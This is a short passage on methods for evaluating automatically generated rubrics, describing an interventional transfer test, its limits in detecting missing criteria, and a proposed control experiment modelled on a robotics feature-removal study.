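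*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) edits an answer so that it passes or fails one criterion in a rubric, then checks whether the result for any criterion in a second rubric changes. If none does, the second rubric probably lacks a matching criterion. This method can detect a missing criterion only if the first rubric already contains it.

Bobu and colleagues ran such a test for robots by recomputing β̂ for recorded pushes with the relevant feature removed. For rubrics, researchers could take comparisons from raters who were asked to value conciseness, then run the discovery method with and without conciseness on the list of criteria. The runs that include it would show how often the method reports a gap when nothing is missing.
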